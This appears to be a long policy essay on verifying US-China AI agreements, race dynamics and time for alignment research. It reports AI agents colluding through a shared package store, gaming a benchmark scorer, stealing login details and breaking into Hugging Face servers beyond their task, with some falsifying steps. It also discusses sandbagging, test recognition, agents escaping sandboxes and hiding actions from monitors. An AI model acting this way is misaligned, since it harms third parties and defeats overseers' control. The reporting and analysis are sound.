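An agreement may allow only models that have passed certain tests. A company could then submit a harmless model for testing and run a more dangerous one. To prevent this, inspectors need to compare the tested model with the one in use. Because models are valuable secrets, inspectors must do this without seeing either one.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Testers can record the file's fingerprint during a test and require the model in use to have the same one. The hard part is proving which file a chip has loaded. Leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot see into. The chip then signs a statement of what it has loaded. Dong's article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University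 in Beijing, proposes something similar for records of which model ran and what it did, so that outsiders could check the records without learning anything about the weights.

Simple verification tools on the chip could be available soon, but MIRI doubts that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Building stronger protection into new chips would take several years, according to Harack and colleagues, and Nvidia or Huawei might have to take part. China would also have to believe that an American chip contained no hidden functions, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to develop. They can be made with simpler, older manufacturing methods, so rival countries could build them together.

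Inspectors can cross-check the chip's statement by recomputation. If the neutral data center reruns sampled questions on the tested model and gets different answers, the company has probably been running a different model. Because this check and the chip's signature depend on different hardware, a cheating company would have to defeat both.

### Whether a model is safe

A fingerprint can show that a model is the one that passed a test, but the test may have been a poor one. Evaluators usually give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record what it manages to do. Physical safeguards such as locks and seals would not prevent most of the problems with these tests. Developers may prepare a model for a published test without making it safer. A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better because it recognizes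 a test. OpenAI's own document on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the model can sometimes recognize tests. MIRI thinks that in 2026 capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

Airlines and oil companies deal with a comparable problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular operation is acceptably safe. This works for aircraft because engineers understand fairly well how wings and engines fail. To write one for a highly capable AI system, developers would have to explain why it would keep behaving well when nobody is checking, which is the hard part of alignment.

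Secrecy adds another difficulty between rival states. If the evaluators keep their tests secret, the other side has to trust that the tests measure what the evaluators say they do and are not used to steal anything. If they publish the tests, developers can train their models to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping some tests secret while developing ways to prove that a private test does what its owner says.

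Governments have only begun to discuss verification tools. Before Trump's meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out how to share ways of testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In September, officials had discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not in operation.

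What an agreement promises determines how far it depends on alignment. Chip counts, power meters, network taps and secure chips are security engineering. Their designers have to defeat tampering, but they don't need to know how to give an AI system good motives. A limit on capability also requires measuring what a model can do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treats pacing as influencing when AI systems above a specified capability level appear, which requires good evaluations but no proof that any system is aligned. Only an agreement that permits a powerful model because it is trustworthy has to wait for progress in alignment.

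### Pilots in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes, and it hosted the chip that Kimpson used. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat it. The red team controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

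Amodo's post describes the two firms' own work and reports no results, so the pilots mainly show that people are building the equipment. The available detection rates come from one chip in a laboratory or from a simulated building. A convincing demonstration would involve a working data center whose operator has the money, skill and motive to cheat.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a report for the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide verification methods into those that rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure. They find that some methods are more mature than others and that China and the United States would need further research and testing to find arrangements both could accept. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

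### How much new technology an agreement needs

Only some agreements on AI would need new verification tools, although "Pacing the Frontier" takes the need for granted. Harack and colleagues sort agreements by whether countries could verify them today. They conclude that countries could already verify agreements to pool resources in a joint project and, with political limitations, agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. They think countries could not yet verify rules on what data centers may compute, which pacing would require, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

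The paper's abstract states that many agreements appear verifiable "even without speculative advances" in technology, meaning that verification would not require a scientific breakthrough. Countries would still have to design, build and install new devices in data centers, and construct the neutral data center.

MIRI's researchers have proposed a cruder method that works sooner, which is to switch chips off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop the premature development of AI systems far smarter than people. Under their draft, inspectors check on site how declared chips are being used. Where they can't check this adequately, the owners switch the chips off and inspectors monitor that they stay off. A camera and a disconnected power cable are enough to verify this, because a chip without electricity can't be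 used for training.

Shutting down chips also stops their useful work. Better verification tools would let a hospital keep using AI while inspectors make sure that the same chips are not training a forbidden model. An agreement that leaves most AI in use therefore needs new technology, while one that shuts much of it down could do without it, though it would help. A government that is very frightened of AI might accept a shutdown, but one that is mildly concerned would probably wait for the tools.

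A country also has to let the inspectors in. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a foreign inspector in their data centers might learn more than whether the country is complying. Keeping AI chips away from sensitive military sites would make access easier to accept, and each country could start doing this on its own.

Negotiators can also limit an agreement to what they can check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground ones, as the policy analyst Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades.

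An AI agreement built on the same principle might cover only training runs large enough to detect from their power use. Developers would then have an incentive to move their work to smaller sites or focus on better algorithms, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Whether the agreement would be worthwhile depends partly on how much cheating the parties can tolerate.

Arms control also offers an example of verification tools widening the range of agreements that governments will consider. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles, developed toward the end of the Cold War, with helping to bring about the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles.

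### Limits on the speed of self-improvement

Amodei wants limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors, modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha objects that this plan needs a tool for measuring the rate of self-improvement from outside, and nobody has built one. He argues that a satellite can count missiles, but a data center where an AI trains its successor looks exactly like one where it answers questions about recipes.

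The comparison with recipes is probably too strong, since the experiments with power meters suggest that training and answering questions leave different traces. Sinha is still right about the larger point, because the traces depend on the type of computation and not on its purpose. Much of AI research consists of AI systems writing code and analyzing experiments, which looks the same on a power meter as answering customers' questions. A training run for a dangerous successor may also look the same as one for a harmless model of similar size.

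A cap on chips or electricity would not reliably limit progress either. If researchers discovered a method that got twice as much out of the same hardware, progress could speed up with no change in measured chip or electricity use. According to Sinha, Amodei concedes that developers may find ways around limits on inputs.

Negotiators could choose something easier to check than the rate of AI research. Amodo gives the example of verifying that a company uses a particular model, which has passed certain evaluations, for its own AI research. This would not reveal how fast the research goes, but it would stop the company from handing the work to a stronger, untested system. Recomputation and fingerprints could support such a rule.

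Without adequate verification tools, somebody has to check from inside the company. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators he proposes the key step for making any commitment to pace AI development verifiable, because they would examine the training process as well as finished models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organization's scientific advisers, emphasizes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and lists whistleblower protection among the useful mechanisms.

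Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sinha replies that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas a company invites its evaluators, pays for the contract and keeps some power to redact what they publish. Within one country, a law could change who employs the evaluators. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to let people the other side trusts into the offices where its most valuable research takes place, since meters cannot do this work.

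## Evidence of danger and protection against cheating as conditions for agreement

Governments may need evidence of danger and protection against cheating, as well as good inspection tools, before they agree to limit AI. A government that thinks AI is harmless has no reason to limit it, and one that expects a rival to steal its models may refuse limits however well inspectors can check them. Alignment researchers are best placed to supply the evidence of danger, while protection against cheating depends on defense.

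### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most striking evidence of danger so far came from a test that went wrong. In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

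Neither barrier held. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents installing software from the same internal store and began leaving messages for one another there. Over five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

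Within hours the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without using the flaw. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents went to Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On July 10 one of them found working login details left exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of July 11 agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

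About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined, although they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own scores. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified steps, all of them small.

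This is good evidence that capable agents can overstep their instructions together, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take power, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and a skeptic could blame their behavior on the broken tasks and poor isolation.

The investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The team could not run the internal research model that was mainly responsible, and it had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still called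 the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, reproducing the behavior, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A foreign government would have good reason to want at least as much before relying on an American company's account of an accident, since evidence it cannot check itself may look like a negotiating tactic.

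### Whom the evidence moved

Company heads reacted first. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down, according to Axios. OpenAI helped word the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and paused some of its training. In his September essay, Amodei warned that a slightly more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

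Sinha notes in The New Indian Express, however, that none of the company heads who endorsed the essay named a rate of progress they would accept. By his account, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had called Trump only a month earlier to stop a proposed industry self-regulator, which they said would entrench the three leading companies. The investor David Sacks argued that the companies need no permission to slow down and that liability for damage already makes misalignment expensive. Sinha replies that the agents attacked a third party rather than OpenAI's customers, and that liability applies only after the harm.

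Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Beijing's first reply was hostile too. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents this as an answer to the call for a slowdown. But the essay that called for the slowdown also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese government does not deny the danger. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security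 risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

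EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists this restriction among the new sources of friction.

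So far, the evidence has helped get the two governments talking about accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on development. The talks may also have other causes. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and Axios reports that this had already drawn the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

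A government can also believe the evidence of danger and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think like that might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### A model of a two-country race

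Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when such reasoning holds. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their preprint has not gone through peer review. It describes two countries with four parameters:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead. Zero means parity.
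- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) is how bad a loss of control would be for everyone, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) stands for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and who could build it. In the formulas, more of it makes the better-placed country less sure of winning.

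Each country either pauses or races. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins that way, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A country that pauses can still win safely, though less often, so a "pause" here is closer to careful development than to a full stop.

If two equally capable countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. The preprint's formulas give a country these expected payoffs at three values of C:

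| Cost C | Rival pauses: pause / race | Rival races: pause / race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 / 0.33 | −0.19 / −0.03 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A country prefers to pause when its rival pauses once C passes about 1.6, but it pauses against a racing rival only once C passes about 8.9. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone reduces the risk less and probably means losing the race. It cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while joining a rival's pause cuts it from about 12% to zero.

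If an incident like the one at Hugging Face raised one government's estimate of C from 1 to 3 while the other's stayed at 1, the unconvinced government would still race whatever its rival did, so the convinced one would do better by racing too. The preprint uses a single cost for both countries and leaves differing beliefs to future work, but its formulas can be applied to each country separately. Applied that way, they imply that evidence has to convince both governments, and that each has to know the other is convinced.

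The fourth outcome, Subversion, appears when one country is well ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2, a little more than the 0.15 boost from racing. The leader would win 88% of the time if both did the same thing, and it pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4. Racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. When C is between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

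Sinha calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and tries to close China's window of opportunity with export controls. He argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. The formulas support him, since a wider gap raises the cost at which the laggard would pause. Lowering W also helps, because the laggard's switching point falls from about 3.6 to 2.2 if W falls from 1 to 0.7. Promises to share the benefits of AI might have this effect, while Trump sent the opposite message with his remark about winning. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier to reach. With σ at 0.2, two equal countries will pause together once C passes about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

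All these numbers depend heavily on the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are uncertain. A government that believed the figure, and thought human extinction more than nine times as bad as victory would be good, ought to pause without waiting for others. Since no government has done so, officials presumably think the danger is smaller. Evidence about how likely a loss of control is may therefore matter more than further descriptions of how bad it would be.

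Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about evidence. In his model the race is already under way, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, and a catastrophe harms both equally whoever causes it. That harm therefore cancels out when either side compares waiting with deploying. Since even a larger catastrophe would give neither side a reason to wait, Tan expects warning shots not to slow the race. He proposes changing the payoffs instead, by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and by sharing the winner's prize.

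One side's restraint doesn't lower the total risk in Tan's model, but it does in Roussel and colleagues', though only slightly while the rival is racing. Tan's assumption fits two countries that expect each other to race whatever happens. It fits less well if governments can still talk, as the United States and China are doing.

### Detecting a violation in time

A government convinced of the danger still has to worry that others will cheat. Nuclear negotiators had the same worry, and no inspection could guarantee finding every hidden missile. Paul Nitze, a leading American arms negotiator during the Cold War, therefore defined "effective verification" more modestly, as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and keep the cheat from benefiting.

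This standard depends as much on responding to violations as on detecting them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written by critics of arms control with the Soviet Union, concluded that detecting a violation is not the same as responding to it. Its example is a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States knew about the radar and then argued at length over what to do.

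Better defenses give inspectors more time to catch cheating. Suppose a secret AI project would give the cheater a dangerous advantage after 12 months, and the other parties need 5 months to respond, perhaps by restarting their own projects. Inspectors then have 7 months to find the project. If better defenses mean the cheater needs 18 months to gain a dangerous advantage, inspectors have 13 months. If they usually need 10 months to find a hidden site, they would usually find it in time only with the better defenses.

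Defenses also let a country tolerate larger violations of an agreement. If power companies and banks use software that a slightly stronger AI system can't break into, a rival gains little ability to attack them from a training run larger than the agreement allows. Inspectors can then ignore small sites and look for big ones.

For AI, nobody has settled what counts as significant. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need to feel able to slow down. None had a clear answer. Qian thinks the threat Americans perceive, which they often base on the wrong things, is more of an obstacle than China's measured capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that does not make up for the chips it lacks. If Qian is right, negotiators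 will need more than better measurements to decide how much cheating they can accept.

### Stolen and copied models

Theft is the hardest kind of cheating to catch with the tools that inspectors would use on data centers. A country that steals a model's weights doesn't need a large training run, so a power meter would detect nothing until the country trained the model further. Securing data centers therefore helps prevent cheating that inspectors would struggle to catch.

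Current security does not look strong enough. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents in the July break-in also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably be more patient. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that stealing lesser secrets than the model weights could wipe out a substantial part of a lead, but suggests that AI might help developers improve their security enough to prevent such attacks reliably.

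Rivals can learn from a model without breaking into its developer's systems. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting also includes theft, the use of published research, and the use of training data that has become cheaper a few months after American companies paid full price for it.

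ChinaTalk puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and estimates that without drafting the gap would be 13 to 14 months. Much of this rests on a calculation by IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that. There is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure, and the gap is also hard to measure because American companies often withhold their best models for months.

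If the estimates are roughly right, they weaken the argument that a slowdown must wait for a treaty. If American companies held each new model back for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing China's agreement.

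Protection against drafting would also give inspectors more time. If the leader stopped and the rival kept going at its usual pace, a 13-month lead would last about twice as long as one of 6.5 months. The lead would double only gradually after drafting stopped, as Chinese companies ran out of fresh models to copy.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards cut the data these customers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect coding, because customers can still see the code and the steps that produced it, and a computer can test whether the code works. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from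 following American models in coding. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

China disputes the accusation behind these measures. When three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. An agreement would have to specify whether learning from a rival's released models counts as cheating.

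### Missile defense and the 1972 treaty

Defense can also make an agreement harder to reach. During the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other because it could strike back after an attack. Suppose each had 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The surviving 100 could still devastate the attacker. But if the attacker had a shield that could stop 100 missiles, it might strike first and expect to survive. The other side would have to build more missiles to get through the shield, or be tempted to strike early itself.

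The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited their defenses in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which came out of the SALT talks and banned nationwide missile shields. Limits on defense can also frighten people. Amanda Berman notes in a paper on a later missile treaty that NATO allies in Europe worried the United States would be less able to respond to a Soviet attack.

The Krasnoyarsk radar matters for the same reason. A radar does no damage by itself, but the treaty restricted large radars because they take years to build and could be an early step toward a nationwide missile defense.

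Whether an AI defense has this effect depends on what it lets its owner do. Disease surveillance in one country doesn't help that country attack another, and its neighbors benefit when it stops an outbreak early. Cyber defense is less clear-cut, because a country whose networks can withstand any retaliation has less to fear from starting a cyberattack, much as a missile shield would have made a first strike less dangerous for the attacker. Countries can reduce the problem by sharing software repairs, which protect both sides. Protection of model weights is harder to share because it is meant to keep the rival from getting the leader's models, and a wider gap between the two makes the laggard slower to agree to a pause.

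## Time for alignment research and the restraint that provides it

Many people who want AI companies to slow down want the time for alignment research. Their argument starts from the state of that research and ends with the need for an agreement:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align AI systems much more capable than today's.
2. Finding out takes calendar time, which extra researchers cannot fully replace.
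3. At the current pace, the more capable systems will arrive before the research is ready.
4. No single developer can slow down for long by itself.
5. Alignment therefore needs collective restraint, with several developers, and perhaps several countries, holding back together.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that developers would spend the extra time on alignment.

### The state of alignment

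Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He gives technical reasons, and the claim is not obviously convenient for him, since his employer earns its money from more capable models.

Developers mainly use two methods to make models behave well. In one, they reward a model during training when its actions fit a written set of principles. This works well in situations that resemble the training and less reliably elsewhere. During the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents did not try to manipulate people, but they attacked servers that had nothing to do with their task. The other method steers a model toward the decent behavior it has already learned about from human writing. Pachocki worries that a model later trained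 intensively on difficult goals may learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal.

Because neither method is reliable, a lot depends on checking the results. OpenAI's main check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so the model has no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this check less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

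Companies other than OpenAI have had similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had broken into outside organizations during tests. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be taken as evidence that alignment is keeping up. But he also says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model's behavior carries over to situations unlike its training, so good behavior in one model is weak evidence about the next. Without such a theory, nobody can show that today's methods will fail, either. The premise is best read as a claim about what developers can justify, and the evidence for that claim is strong.

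### Research in parallel and research in sequence

Nate Soares (2022), who worked at MIRI, argued in *A note about differential technological development* that some alignment research needs time that developers can't make up for by hiring more researchers. He distinguished research that many people can do at the same time from research that has to happen in sequence because each idea builds on the one before.

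He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people does not speed them up. If the AI is 26 years away, researchers who start all four now will finish a year before it arrives. If a research project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but also brings the AI two years closer, only 24 years remain. That is too short to finish any of the four long pieces, so the project has made things worse.

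Soares was answering researchers who defended work that advanced both capabilities and alignment on the grounds that it helped alignment more. He thought they were using up scarce years to do work that others could do later in parallel.

It is harder to say whether alignment needs parallel or serial research. Soares thinks observing how models behave can mostly be done in parallel, since thousands of people can test a model at once. He thinks a theory of how minds pursue goals would mostly be developed in sequence, and compares it to Einstein's general relativity, which took one person years of concentrated thought. Fields also sometimes have to wait for a new generation to see past the old one's concepts. Much current work falls in between.

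Commenters on the post objected that engineering is much easier to divide among people than theory, as fast technical progress in wartime suggests. Another commenter replied that engineers can divide up a problem only after someone has worked out what the problem is, and that alignment had not reached that stage. A user of the LessWrong forum later asked for ideas on dividing the theoretical work among many people, in *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, but admitted this might look impossible.

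One commenter thought that alignment might not need a complete theory. If AI improves gradually, rough methods that work on current systems could be enough to get those systems' help in aligning slightly stronger ones, and so on. But the methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, and the commenter expected that even this more optimistic route would require an agreement not to build systems that nobody knows how to align.

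Soares's example also shows that the value of extra time depends on how much time remains. If the longest piece of work takes 25 years, two more years are decisive when 24 remain but do almost nothing when only three remain. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would therefore make a big difference only if the essential work can mostly be done in parallel or its longest sequence is short. His confidence comes from a change in the models researchers can study. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn from them directly.

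Nobody has measured how much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. AI systems might shorten the sequence by thinking faster than people, and *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by Carlsmith, argues that automation is worth trying partly because human researchers are slow and scarce. But some of the work almost certainly takes calendar time, because even a well-staffed team has to train a model, watch it in use and let outsiders check the findings before it knows whether a method worked.

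### Whether the stronger systems will arrive first

Amodei, like METR, attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI systems that help build their successors. Pachocki thinks the pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023. He warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

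On November 22 he published figures to support this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that they are based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main set of texts and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Below 0.8, which corresponds to about 45%, OpenAI saw sudden gains in hacking and mathematics.

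These gains were hard to foresee. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded a model that scored about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7. He says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Alignment researchers can hardly prepare for an ability that nobody has predicted.

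He thinks deep learning research could see a similar avalanche of discoveries "as soon as 2027". AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring too, but he doesn't think it will do so fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

There are reasons to be less sure about the dates. Pachocki and Amodei rely heavily on internal results that outsiders cannot check. They also explain the acceleration differently. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. If he is right, some of the speed may come from past investments and might not last. Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, have median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030 for an AI that fully automates software engineering.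 The later date would give alignment researchers several times as long as the earlier one, but it would not help much with research that takes 25 years.

### An illustrative estimate of what pacing could gain

Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the AI Futures Project, give an example in which regulated pacing cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. They chose the numbers "for the sake of example" and call themselves highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The example makes these assumptions:

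- At full speed, AI goes from fully automating coding to outdoing top human experts at virtually all mental work in 1.5 years.
- Three companies are at the frontier.
- Independent assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk, and the government holds it to an average of roughly 1% a month.
- The United States slows down only as far as it can while staying ahead of China.

If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a takeover every month, the chance that at least one does so within 17 months is about 40% (1 − 0.99^51). But pacing is supposed to make the period longer than the 18 months it would last at full speed. If it lasted 30 months, each company would have to average about 0.6% a month to keep the total risk at 40%. The 1% figure is therefore too lenient, unless the slower period is hardly longer than the fast one.

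Most of the benefit also depends on the example's starting risk of 75%. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, recalls Amodei putting the chance of disaster at about 15–25%. If the risk at full speed were 20% and pacing cut it by the same proportion, it would fall to about 11%. That is still a very large gain for a delay of a year or so, but a government would be weighing the downsides of delay against a reduction of nine percentage points, compared with 35 in the example.

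Lifland and colleagues do not consider 40% acceptable by ordinary standards. They compare their limit with that of the US aviation regulator, which allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so an American slowdown without China could gain at most about a year. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

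### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers have voluntarily stopped some of their work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported on September 1 that Anthropic had done the same, although it had earlier said that it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails held. Anthropic said it suspended the riskier part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skill.

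OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI used the time to test its defenses by having teams of agents attack them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their sealed environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to reach. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

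One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI fixed what it found, tightened its monitoring and shutdown systems, and on October 1, after an 11-day pause, resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, this time without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

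OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because its researchers had safety concerns. Stopping a release gives society more time to adapt, but it does not necessarily slow the research.

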